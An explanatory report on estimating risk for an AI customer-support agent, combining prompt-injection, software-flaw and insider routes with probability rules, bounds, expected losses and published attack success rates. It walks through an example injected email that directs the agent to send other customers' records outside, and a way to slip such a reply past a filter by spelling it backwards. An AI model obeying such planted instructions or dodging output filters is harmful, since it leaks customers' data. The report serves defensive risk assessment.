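# From model risk to application risk: counting model weaknesses, known software vulnerabilities and insiders together

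## What a model risk estimate leaves out

An AI application consists of an AI model, the prompts and data that go into it, the tools it can use, the software that serves it, the permissions it holds and the people who run it. A risk assessment of an application estimates how likely a particular harm is and how large it would be.

Much of the evidence concerns the model alone. Testers attack a model and report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the model do what the attacker wants. Such tests support an estimate of model-level risk, which is the chance that the model behaves harmfully, under attack or in error, measured apart from any particular deployment. But a company can lose its customers' data without anyone manipulating the model, because an attacker can exploit a flaw in the surrounding software or an employee can copy the data. An estimate for the whole application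 has to cover the total risk surface, meaning every route to the losses that matter, including how likely each route is and how large the resulting loss would be.

### Risk and its parts

The vocabulary comes from general information security. *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2012, treats risk as a function of the harm an event would do and the likelihood that it happens. Risk in this sense always belongs to a stated event, such as "customer records leave the company within a year", rather than to a general claim such as "the model is unsafe". A harm specified in this way is a loss event. The example includes a time limit because NIST assesses likelihood over a specific time frame.

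A threat source is whoever or whatever sets a harmful event in motion. NIST includes hostile attackers, people who make mistakes, failing equipment or software, and disasters outside anyone's control. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat source could exploit, such as a flaw in the code or a badly designed procedure. Safeguards are protective measures, which in NIST's glossary include personnel security and locked buildings. Impact is the size of the harm. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

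Several threat sources can produce the same event. In NIST's example, a server can go offline because of a denial-of-service attack, a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut. Someone who estimated only the chance of the attack, however accurately, would not know the chance of an outage.

In NIST's procedure for estimating likelihood, the assessor first estimates how likely it is that somebody starts the attack, then how likely the attack is to cause harm once started, and then combines the two. An attack success rate covers only part of the second estimate, the chance that the model obeys the attacker in the test. Whether obedience leads to a loss depends on what the model can reach. The rate also doesn't measure how often attackers will try or how large the loss would be.

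NIST uses the term "threat scenario" for a series of events, ordered in time, that leads from one or more threat sources to harm. This report calls it a "route", meaning one way a loss event can happen, from entry point to harm. An assessor can look for routes by starting from the attackers, the weaknesses or the harm. A model test starts from a weakness. For an application, it is better to start from the harm and work backwards, because that is how the assessor finds routes that involve software flaws or insiders. NIST warns that any starting point can hide some risks, and suggests repeating the analysis from a different one.

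### A support agent and its layers

In this example, an invented company runs a customer-support agent, a language model connected to tools. The agent reads customers' emails, queries a customer database and sends replies. The loss event is that, within a year, customer records reach someone with no right to them. A reply that gives a customer her own order details does not count.

Published frameworks divide such a system in different ways. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the US research organisation MITRE, uses four elements: the environment (network, computing and storage), the platform (application software and operating system), the model, and the data that trained or tuned it. The company's customer database has no obvious place in this list because it is not training data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*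 (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) covers a wider system that includes prompts, memory, tools, monitoring and human operators, but it includes general software flaws only where the language model changes the attack or its effect. Assessing the support agent requires both lists, which together give seven layers.

Model tests examine only one layer, the model. The company probably did not train it, and Kressel and colleagues note that most organisations obtain models with little or no way to determine the risk of running them.

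For each email, the application combines the company's standing instructions, the text of the email and any database results into one prompt, so the model receives a stranger's words together with the company's own.

The data layer consists of the customer database, logs and stored conversations. Natanzi and Tang point out that each location needs its own protection, because training a model not to repeat memorised text doesn't stop a database from returning too much.

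Tools turn the model's text into effects. This agent has two, a database query and outgoing email.

Serving software is everything that runs the model and passes requests to and from it, including the model server, the mail connector, the libraries and the operating system. It has the same kinds of flaws as other software. Google's *Risks*, a catalogue of threats to AI systems, cites critical flaws in TorchServe, a widely used model server, that let attackers run their own code remotely.

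Permissions determine how far a failure can spread. A model that is deceived in one reply exposes one record if its query tool can open only the record of the customer who wrote in, but it may expose the whole table if the tool can read all of it.

Human oversight covers the people who approve actions, watch for problems and respond to them. In the example, the agent sends its replies without anyone approving them first, and staff review the logs afterwards.

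Google also sorts its risks by who can reduce them, the model's creator or the "model consumer" who builds an application on it. It assigns prompt injection to both, but assigns flaws in connected software and unintended actions by an agent to the application's builder alone. A model's creator has little basis for estimating risks that depend on software and permissions someone else will choose later.

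### One model, two deployments

Natanzi and Tang make the same point in formal terms. They describe a deployment as a tuple, an ordered list of six elements:

$$S = (M, C, D, T, A, H)$$

Here *M* is the model, *C* the pipeline that assembles prompts and context, *D* the data sources it can reach, *T* the tools and outside interfaces, *A* the authority delegated to the system, and *H* human oversight and incident response. Two deployments can share *M* and differ in every other term. The table compares the support agent with a public chatbot that runs on the same model.

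| Element | Public chatbot without tools | Customer-support agent |
|---|---|---|
| *M*: model | Model X | Model X |
| *C*: context | Instructions and the user's messages | Instructions, emails from strangers, database results |
| *D*: data | The conversation only | Customer database |
| *T*: tools | None | Database query, outgoing email |
| *A*: authority | None outside the chat window | Reads customer records, sends mail in the company's name |
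| *H*: oversight | Abuse monitoring | Staff review logs after replies have gone out |

Natanzi and Tang give a public chatbot without tools a "medium" priority and an email agent a "high" one. These ratings are their judgements, not measured frequencies, and they expect users to adjust them to the case. For the loss event in the example, the gap is wider than the labels suggest, even though Model X's attack success rate could be identical in both columns. An attacker who can make the chatbot say anything still can't get customer records through it, because it has no access to them. Its medium rating reflects other harms, such as unsafe content and abuse.

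The survey also proposes a priority score, *R* = *f*(*E*, *F*, *I*, *D*, *O*). The inputs are exposure, the feasibility of the attack, impact, the maturity of the defences (a new meaning for *D*) and observability, which is the ability to reconstruct an event afterwards. Natanzi and Tang do not specify *f*, so the formula is a list of things to consider and nobody can compute a likelihood from it.

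The tuple has no element for serving software. Its only human element is oversight, so it represents people as a safeguard and not as a threat source, although the survey lists the "insider or operator" elsewhere among its types of attacker.

Whether an action is a failure also depends on context. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same action by an agent can be legitimate or a violation, depending on whose instruction led to it and what purpose it serves. Suppose the support agent emails an invoice to an outside address. If the customer on the invoice asked for it, the agent did its job. But if a stranger planted the request in a message, sending the same email violates two properties the paper defines: source authorisation, which requires that commands come from authenticated sources, and data isolation, which requires that information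 go only to those allowed to see it.

Changing an application's design can therefore change its risk even if the model stays the same. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises that, until models can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions, an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate externally. The support agent has all three. Limiting it to trusted senders would defeat its purpose, since customers are mostly strangers. Without the database, it couldn't answer most questions. The practical option is to restrict what it sends, for instance by having a person approve each reply that contains customer data. An attacker could deceive the model just as easily, but would also have to get the reply past the reviewer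 to obtain any customer records. Meta concedes that this can fail too, because people approve warnings without reading them.

### Three routes to the same loss

Customer records can leave the invented company through an injected email, through a known software flaw or through an insider.

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. On this route, the attacker sends the support address a message that looks like a complaint but contains an instruction to look up other customers and send their details to a given address. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes the combination that makes the theft possible: private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. These are close to Meta's three properties.

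The attack works because a language model does not separate instructions from data. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database can keep commands apart from data. A language model receives the company's instructions and the stranger's email as one run of text and predicts what comes next, so the two differ only in what they contain. Training and filters make an injection less likely to work, but David C expects that they may never remove the danger, and PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a security vendor's benchmark from autumn 2026, still records successful attacks on frontier models from every provider. Some risk therefore remains, and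 developers have to limit it through design. To judge its impact, David C advises assuming the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

Writers disagree about how prompt injection relates to jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its own safety rules. Google classifies jailbreaks as a type of prompt injection, while Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", treats them as separate. The distinction affects which test results are relevant, because a model's resistance to requests for dangerous recipes is weak evidence about whether it will follow instructions in an email to forward a customer list.

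The software route bypasses the model. An attacker finds that the company's model server or mail connector has a publicly recorded flaw, uses it to get inside and copies the database. Such flaws usually carry a number from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that MITRE maintains with US government sponsorship. Each CVE record describes the type of flaw, the vendor and the affected code. The US National Vulnerability Database then adds details such as severity scores and affected versions. This work now focuses on flaws that attackers are known to exploit, software the federal government uses and software it defines as critical, so a flaw in a little-known AI library may have a CVE number but no further analysis from the database.

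Severity scores follow the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. In its current versions, 7.0 to 8.9 is "high" and 9.0 or above is "critical". The scores are not probabilities, and *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". NVD supplies only the base score, which reflects the flaw's innate characteristics. CVSS has separate metrics for whether attackers are using the flaw and what damage it would do in a particular organisation, but NVD does not supply them. When a vendor announces a flaw without giving details, NVD assumes the worst and assigns 10.0, so a top score sometimes reflects missing information.

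An insider is a person with authorised access who causes harm, deliberately or by mistake. In the example, a support worker could export the customer table before joining a competitor, or an administrator could attach the wrong file to an email, and neither would need the agent to do so. Natanzi and Tang note that insiders may also have access to an AI system's prompts, logs and deployment settings. An administrator who widens the agent's database permissions, whether for convenience or to cause harm, makes every later injected email more dangerous. The routes can therefore depend on one another, which makes their combined risk harder to calculate.

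Attackers also move between routes. NIST uses the term "threat shifting" for adversaries changing the timing, target or method of an attack in response to a safeguard. More sophisticated adversaries tend to choose the easiest route. If the company makes its agent much harder to deceive, some of the people who wanted the customer list will try the mail connector instead, or look for an employee to bribe.

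## How separate risks combine: the mathematics

An assessor needs two rules of probability to turn estimates for the support agent's three routes into one yearly likelihood. One rule combines the steps within a route, and the other combines the routes. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) apply both in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Their method, from the research organisation SaferAI, estimates the harm that attackers could do with AI's help, but the arithmetic works just as well for attacks on an AI application.

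The numbers in the support agent example are made up. In a real assessment, the model's attack success rate (1% here) would come from controlled tests, the software likelihood (4% a year) from vulnerability records, and the insider likelihood (2% a year) from insider cases and surveys.

### Steps along a route

A route leads to harm only if every step in it succeeds. Write *p*₁ for the probability of the first step, *p*₂ for the probability of the second given that the first succeeded, and so on. Then

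$$P_{\text{route}} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k$$

Suppose the company receives 200 injected emails a year. The model follows the instructions in 1% of them and writes a reply that contains other customers' records. An outbound filter, a program that checks replies before they go out, misses 5% of those replies. A single injected email therefore succeeds with probability 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000.

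This is right only if the 5% is the filter's failure rate on replies that a deceived model wrote. The filter's vendor may have measured it on ordinary mistakes, such as an employee pasting the wrong customer's address. An attacker who can make the model send a customer list can also ask the model to spell every word backwards, and the filter might miss most such replies.

If the company knows the two rates but not how they are related, it can only put limits on the result. These limits carry the name of the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

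$$\max(0,\; p_1 + p_2 - 1) \;\le\; P(\text{both steps succeed}) \;\le\; \min(p_1, p_2)$$

The probability that a single email gets past both the model and the filter can be anywhere from zero to 1%. At 1%, which is 20 times the product of the two rates, the filter adds no protection because it misses every email that deceives the model. Over a year with 200 emails, the likelihood that at least one gets past both is about 10% if we use the product and about 87% if we use the upper end.

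Reliability engineers have met this problem in fault trees, diagrams of how component failures combine into a system failure. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) discusses one for a pressure tank. An early analysis of the tank treated the component failures as independent. A later one allowed for dependence, used ranges instead of single probabilities, and showed that the early analysis had underestimated the chance of failure. Estimates of the chance that several safeguards all fail are especially prone to this error, because multiplying their failure rates quickly produces a very small number.

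### Several routes to one loss

The loss event happens if at least one route succeeds, so the simplest approach is to work out the chance that none does and subtract it from one. For independent routes,

$$P_{\text{total}} = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

The rule first applies to the emails, since each is a separate chance of a loss. The probability that all 200 fail is 0.9995²⁰⁰, or about 90.5%, which leaves 9.5% for the model route. Adding the software route at 4% and the insider route at 2% gives

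$$P_{\text{total}} = 1 - (0.905 \times 0.96 \times 0.98) = 0.149$$

or 14.9% a year. Simple addition gives 15.5%, which is slightly too high because it counts a year with losses by two routes twice. The error is small when the events are rare, but three independent routes with a 50% chance each would add up to 150%, while the correct figure is 87.5%.

The rule also fails when routes share a step. Suppose two routes both begin with the theft of the same administrator's password, which has a 10% chance, and each then has a 50% chance of success. Each route has a likelihood of 5%, and treating them as independent gives a 9.75% chance that at least one succeeds. But neither can succeed without the password, and with it the chance that at least one does is 75%, so the correct answer is 7.5%. Murray and colleagues avoid this mistake by calculating a shared step directly instead of combining the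 totals for the routes. When an attacker has to commit to one option, for example because trying a second would expose the first, they count only the chosen option.

If nobody knows how the routes are related, the total still has limits:

$$\max(p_1, \dots, p_n) \;\le\; P_{\text{total}} \;\le\; \min(1,\; p_1 + \dots + p_n)$$

For the support agent, the total lies between 9.5% and 15.5%. It is 15.5% if no two routes succeed in the same year, and 9.5% if software and insider losses happen only in years when an injected email has succeeded. Assuming the routes are independent gives 14.9%, which is close to the top of the range, as it always is for rare events. So if the three yearly figures are right, this assumption can understate the total by at most 0.6 percentage points. Assuming that the model and its filter fail independently could understate the risk from the model route by far more,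 so an assessor with limited time should examine the steps within a route first.

By the same formula, halving the attack success rate to 0.5% reduces the risk from the model route to 4.9%, but the total risk falls only to 10.5%. A model that never obeyed an injected instruction would still leave a 5.9% risk from the software and insider routes.

The 5.9% figure does not account for threat shifting. If attackers who gave up on the model turned to the software and raised the software likelihood from 4% to 6%, the total with a perfect model would be 7.9%.

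### Common causes

The calculation so far assumes that the filter has a separate 95% chance of catching each of the 200 emails. But the filter can stop working entirely. An administrator might switch it off after it blocks some legitimate replies, then forget to switch it back on. This is a common-cause failure, meaning a single failure that makes many attacks more likely to succeed at once.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the filter is off for the whole year. In such a year, every reply that the model writes for an attacker gets out, and the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 86.6%. The likelihood for the model route is the average over the two kinds of year, weighted by how likely each kind is:

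$$0.95 \times 9.5\% + 0.05 \times 86.6\% = 13.4\%$$

A small chance of complete failure raises the total for all three routes from 14.9% to 18.5%, an increase almost as large as the software route's contribution.

The expected number of successful emails nearly doubles, from 0.1 to 0.195 a year, but the chance of at least one rises by only about two-fifths, because the extra successes come together. A year without the filter brings two of them on average. If the same average failure rate applied evenly to every email, the chance of at least one loss would be 17.7% rather than 13.4%, but years with several losses would be less common. An assessor who reports only the chance of at least one loss will miss this difference.

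Common causes can also connect different routes. A security team that is months behind on software updates is probably also behind on reviewing access logs, which helps both the outside attacker and the dishonest employee. Murray and colleagues represent such a cause as a "common parent" in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event's probability depends on the events that feed into it. Their example is the attacker's skill, which affects several steps of an attack. The assessor estimates the probability of each state of the parent, then the other probabilities given each state. The filter calculation above is the simplest case, where the parent is either on or off.

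If 9.5%, 4% and 2% are already correct averages over good and bad years, a cause that makes the routes succeed in the same years lowers the total, because the losses overlap. The danger is that the assessor estimated each figure for a normal year and left out the bad years. This happened with the filter, whose original 5% failure rate assumed it was switched on. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events. Engineers who analyse safety systems look for groups of components that one event could disable, then add that event to the model as a separate entry. For the support agent, a similar search might start with what the routes share, such as an administrator account, a cloud provider or the logging system.

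### The hardest step and the easiest route

As a shortcut, many assessments rate a route by its hardest step, because an attacker has to get past it, and rate the application by its easiest route, on the assumption that an attacker will choose it. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026), a threat-modelling framework for AI agents, uses a version of this rule. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) applies it to the part of the CVSS score that describes how easy a flaw is to exploit.

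In terms of probability, the shortcut takes the minimum along each route and the maximum across routes. The minimum is the upper Fréchet limit for steps that must all succeed, so it overstates a route's likelihood unless the steps are as closely linked as possible. For one injected email, it gives 1%, while multiplication gives 0.05%. The maximum is the lower Fréchet limit for alternative routes, so it understates the total. With the correct yearly figures for the three routes, it gives 9.5%, while the total is 14.9%. Because the two errors go in opposite directions, the final figure can't be relied on as either an upper or a lower limit.

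The shortcut also ignores most changes to a system. A second filter that misses 5% of harmful replies would not lower the 1%, although it could cut the real likelihood twentyfold if it worked independently of the first. Patching the software route completely would leave the answer at 9.5%, and so would adding new routes that are no easier than the first. With ten independent routes at 9.5% each, the real yearly likelihood is 63%. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact. They partly make up for this with a second view that covers every feasible path, and leave a formal method of combination to future work.

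The shortcut's one advantage is that an assessor can use it with ratings such as "low", "moderate" and "high" when there are no probabilities to multiply. Finding the largest or smallest of several ratings requires only that they are in the right order.

### Why ratings cannot be added or averaged

An ordinal scale ranks things without stating how far apart they are. Likelihood ratings from 1 to 5 are usually ordinal, so a 4 is more likely than a 2 but not necessarily twice as likely. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) follows the psychologist S. S. Stevens's classification, in which addition requires a scale with equal intervals and multiplication requires a ratio scale, which also has a true zero. Ordinal ratings therefore support neither operation, while probabilities and sums of money are on ratio scales and support both.

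*Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), which examines the practice of multiplying risk scores in IT security, suggests replacing the numbers with letters. B and C carry the same information as 2 and 3, but nobody would know what B times C means.

The numbers assigned to rating levels can decide which risk ranks first. Suppose an assessor rates the support agent's model route 4 for likelihood and 2 for impact, and the insider route 2 for likelihood and 3 for impact. Multiplying gives 8 for the model and 6 for the insider. If the third impact level is labelled 5 instead of 3, the insider scores 10 and ranks first, even though the levels are in the same order and the assessor's opinion hasn't changed.

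Krisper gives an example, originally from the risk analyst Anthony Cox, in which a US military safety standard ranks two risks in the wrong order. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the standard's top frequency rating. The one-ounce leaks get the lowest severity rating, so the standard rates them a medium risk, while it rates the ten-pound leak a high risk. But the first machine loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

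It is easy to make the same mistake with CVSS scores because they look like measurements. *Gotta Catch 'em All* (2023) finds no widely accepted way to aggregate them for software made of several components, and warns that adding them up can make many minor flaws look like a serious one. Averaging them can hide a serious flaw among minor ones. A server with one flaw rated 9.8 and nine rated 2.0 has an average score of about 2.8. If the company fixes the nine minor flaws, the server becomes safer, but its average rises to 9.8.

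The rules in this section need probabilities as inputs. A company that has only ratings can sort its risks roughly, or it can ask its experts what yearly probability they mean by "high".

### Losses in money

The 14.9% likelihood counts every loss equally, although the three routes would do very different amounts of damage. A deceived agent may leak a few customers' records in one reply, while an attacker inside the server can copy the whole database. Suppose a leak by the agent costs the company $50,000, an attack on the server costs $2 million, and an insider's export of part of the customer table costs $500,000. For each route, the expected annual loss is the expected number of losses in a year multiplied by the cost of each.

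| Route | Chance of at least one loss in a year | Expected losses a year | Cost of each loss | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected email | 9.5% | 0.10 | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Software flaw | 4% | 0.04 | $2 million | $80,000 |
| Insider | 2% | 0.02 | $500,000 | $10,000 |
| All routes | 14.9% | 0.16 | | $95,000 |

The email row uses 0.10 rather than 9.5% because more than one email can succeed in a year. For the other two routes, the table assumes at most one loss a year.

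The email route is the most likely to cause a loss but has the lowest average cost. Halving the attack success rate would lower the chance of a loss from 14.9% to 10.5% but save only $2,500 a year on average. Halving the software likelihood would lower the chance only to 13.1% but save $40,000. A company should therefore work on the model first if it wants as few incidents as possible, and on its software patches first if it wants to lose as little money as possible. Even when the common cause creates a 5% chance of a year without the filter, the email route costs an average of $9,750, slightly less than the insider route.

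Expected losses add up whether or not the routes are independent, so the $95,000 would be correct even if software and insider losses always happened together. But an average shows little about the worst years, which depend on how the routes are related. If software and insider losses are independent, both happen in the same year with probability 0.04 × 0.02, or once in 1,250 years, and together cost $2.5 million. If every insider loss falls in a year with a software loss, this combined loss happens once in 50 years.

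Financial risk managers have studied this problem at length. They often judge a set of risks by its Value-at-Risk, a loss that the total exceeds only with some small, chosen probability, or by its Expected Shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. An insurer, or a company that a $2.5 million loss would bankrupt, needs such measures as well as the average loss. According to *Extended Convolution Bounds on the Fréchet Problem* (2025), assumptions about dependence significantly affect both measures of a sum of losses.

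### Uncertain inputs

The support agent's figures are more exact than any real ones would be. A careful assessor would say that the attack success rate is probably around 1% but could be several times higher or lower. Monte Carlo simulation carries this uncertainty through to the result. A computer draws a value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of totals instead of a single number.

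Using a single best guess for each input can give a total that is too low, even when each guess is reasonable. Suppose the attack success rate is equally likely to be 0.25%, 1% or 4%, with the filter on and the other inputs unchanged. The total for the three routes is 8.2%, 14.9% or 37.0%. These average 20%, well above the 14.9% that the middle value gives, because the range extends further above 1% than below it.

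The method of Murray and colleagues breaks risk down into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The company's 200 emails, for example, might come from 20 attackers who send ten each. Separating these two numbers is useful because they have different causes. A new tool might attract more attackers without increasing the number of attempts each one makes.

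For each factor, experts state a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the two. They then discuss their answers and revise them. The analysts fit a curve to each expert's estimate. For probabilities they use the Beta distribution, which cannot go below 0 or above 1. For quantities such as attempts or dollars, they use the PERT distribution, a related curve that has a minimum *a*, a most likely value *m*, a maximum *b* and a mean of

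$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

If the company estimated that 200 injected emails were most likely, with a minimum of 50 and a maximum of 1,000, the mean would be about 308.

In each run, the simulation picks one expert at random and draws every input from that expert's curves. It then multiplies the inputs along each route and combines the routes using the rules above. Using one expert per run keeps the relationships between a person's answers. Someone who thinks attackers are highly skilled will probably give high figures for several steps, and mixing different experts' answers within a run would lose that pattern.

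The method's simplifications mostly make the results too low. Murray and colleagues set the probability of any route outside the model to zero, including routes they forgot. They don't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although they expect an easier target to attract more attackers. Because their experts' ranges describe uncertainty about an average, the method probably underestimates total risk where rare, enormous losses dominate. They recommend modelling such losses separately.

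Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The nine human experts consulted for part of the study disagreed much more about how AI changes quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about how it changes probabilities. The report recommends against using its exact figures for decisions at this stage. Its more useful results are comparisons, such as which steps of an attack AI helps with most.

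A simulation that draws each input separately also assumes that the inputs are independent, unless the analyst builds in a connection. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) presents an alternative for cases where the evidence doesn't support an exact probability curve for each input or any particular connection between them. The analyst gives each uncertain input a pair of curves that enclose all the plausible ones. The method cuts each input's range into slices, combines every slice of one input with every slice of the others, and finds the lowest and highest result within each combination. It then searches every way of spreading probability over the combinations that is consistent with what is known about each input separately. The output is a pair of limits, like Fréchet's, for the whole model. In Iskandar's worked example,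 analyses that ignored or simplified dependence gave a narrower range of plausible outcomes.

The limits on the total risk can be very wide when they reflect the uncertainty in the inputs. If the attack success rate could be anything from 0.25% to 4%, the likelihood of the model route runs from 2.5% to 33%. With software at 4%, insiders at 2% and no assumption about how the routes are related, the total could be anywhere from 4% to 39%. A company may find that range too vague to act on, but it does show that better tests of the model would narrow the estimate more than further study of how the routes are related.

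Monte Carlo simulation cannot turn a rating into a probability. *CORTEX* (2025), a scoring framework for AI risks, combines likelihood and impact ratings with five further factors, using fixed weights, and then runs a simulation on the result. Its entry for failures to escalate problems between people and AI scores 0.543, and 90% of the simulated scores fall below about 0.556. The simulation shows only how much the score changes when the ratings change, so the narrow spread does not make 0.543 a 54% probability. To get a probability, someone would still have to find out how often events with that score occur.

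### Adding up components: CENTRY

The calculations above combine routes. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, combine components instead. CENTRY is a proposed monitoring system that follows a deployed AI system's inputs and actions, continually estimates how much risk each component contributes, and restricts a component when its share grows too large. It defines risk as expected harm, as in the last column of the table, and splits it into three parts:

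$$R \approx R^{(D)} + R^{(H)} + R^{(M)}$$

Here *D* stands for datasets, *H* for hardware and *M* for models and algorithms.

Adding expected losses is correct for the support agent's three routes, because each loss belongs to exactly one route. Adding is harder to justify for components, because a single route usually passes through several. The email route costs $5,000 a year and causes a loss only if both the model and the filter fail. Making either one perfect would save the whole $5,000, so crediting each with what it could save gives $10,000 of risk where only $5,000 exists. Any split of the $5,000 between them, such as half each, is a convention.

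The effects of separate changes can't be added either. Doubling the attack success rate or the filter's failure rate alone raises the route's cost from $5,000 to $10,000. Doubling both raises it to $20,000, an increase of $15,000 rather than $10,000. The extra $5,000 comes from the interaction between the two changes.

Banerjee and Raju describe the split as a practical device for estimation, diagnosis and budgeting. They do not claim that the components are causally independent or that anyone could identify each one's effect from behaviour alone. The user's rating procedure determines how interactions are divided among the three terms. The sum is therefore workable for tracking one system over time with one procedure, but it is risky to compare the "model risk" of two systems whose owners divided the interactions differently. The method used to estimate the components' states treats each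 one separately, given the same history of inputs and actions, and does not represent dependence between them.

The larger difficulty is that the three terms leave out most of the support agent's risk. In CENTRY, datasets are mainly training data, so neither the mail connector nor the employee with database access fits naturally into the sum, yet the routes through them account for $90,000 of the $95,000. Banerjee and Raju call the three-part split a "deliberately restricted first approximation" and say that users can add terms for deployment context, human oversight, external tools and interactions.

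CENTRY also gives each component a budget, the most risk it may contribute. Suppose the company adapted this idea to its routes and allowed $10,000 a year for injected emails, $60,000 for software and $30,000 for insiders. The actual total of $95,000 is within the combined budget of $100,000, but the software route is $20,000 over its limit. Because unused budget in one place can hide an excess in another, Banerjee and Raju also require each component to stay within its own limit. Even then, they add, the whole system is within budget only if the company leaves room for the error in the split.

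Extra terms would still need evidence from another source, because CENTRY bases its running estimates on the AI system's inputs and actions. Those would not show an employee copying the customer table directly from the database.

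## Controlled tests of the model: from attack success rate to yearly likelihood

The calculation for the support agent assumed that its model follows 1% of injected emails. A company would get that figure from a controlled test, and the result depends heavily on who attacks, how often they try, and what the testers count as a success. In tests that Anthropic published in September 2026, the attack success rate of one model, Claude Fable 5.1, ranged from 0.07% to 57%.

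### How testers measure the rate

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a benchmark of prompt injections that Gray Swan, a security firm, built with government AI institutes in the UK and the US and several model developers. In each of its 37 scenarios, an agent has a realistic task in coding, tool use or the control of a graphical desktop, and the material it reads contains a hidden instruction meant to cause irreversible harm, such as the theft of private data or an unintended payment. Gray Swan took the attacks from public competitions to break frontier models, then removed duplicates and kept 1,804 that transferred well from one model to another.

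Competitors tailor their attacks to the models they are given, so those models tend to do worse on the benchmark than later models. Anthropic therefore reports only models that the competitors never attacked. This makes the comparison fairer, but a new model may score well partly because nobody had yet written attacks for it. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) states formally that, for tasks with a definite verdict, the attack success rate is a sound estimate of vulnerability, but only to the fixed family of attacks in the test.

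Fixed sets also become less useful as models improve. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* reported that the company's latest models scored too well on the common robustness tests for the tests to be informative. OpenAI responded by training an automated attacker through self-play, a method in which models improve by competing.

Gray Swan also has an automated attacker, Shade, which combines search, reinforcement learning and human ideas. For the coding test, Gray Swan trained Shade on the test's scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against Fable 5.1. Anthropic still considers this setup deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know how the system is deployed and risk detection with each attempt. Only the first reason holds for the support agent. Outsiders can't see its instructions, but anyone can email it, read the answer and try again, and staff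 look at the logs only after the replies have gone out.

Tests also need a way to decide whether an attack worked. Anthropic's browser test uses a program for this. Other tests use a second language model as the judge, which attackers can also manipulate. Maloyan's automated search for manipulative text succeeded in up to 73.8% of attempts against a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, acting as judge. With a committee of seven different models as the judge, the rate fell to 19.3%.

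Ordinary mistakes by the judge matter most when successes are rare. If the true rate is 0.1% and the judge wrongly reports a success in 1% of the failed attempts, the test will show about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. Instead of using a judge model, the company with the support agent could fill a test database with invented customers and search every outgoing reply for their details, although a simple search would miss details the model had spelled backwards.

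### Rates for current models

The table gives the September results for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the model's successor, but few published results show as clearly how much the attack success rate depends on the test. The safeguards in the last column are probes that inspect whatever a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the browser test, they also include a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

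| Test | Attacks | Tries per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success | Successful attempts with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | Fixed set from competitions | Up to 15 | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 tries | Not tested |
| Graphical desktop | Shade | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% |
| Browser | Human experts, working against an older model | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |
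| Coding | Shade | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% |
| Coding | Stronger version of Shade | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% |

The support agent receives 200 injected emails a year, and its filter misses 5% of them. If the four lower rates without safeguards carried over to this agent, they would give yearly likelihoods of a loss by the email route of 0.7%, 23%, 60% and 99.7%. Refining the combination rules could not correct the error from choosing the wrong row.

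None of the rows closely matches the support agent, which reads emails and calls tools. The nearest equivalents are the tool-use scenarios in Gray Swan's benchmark, where no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 tries. But those attacks came from the fixed set, which is the least demanding test. Anthropic's adaptive tests covered coding and the graphical desktop, not the kind of work that the support agent does.

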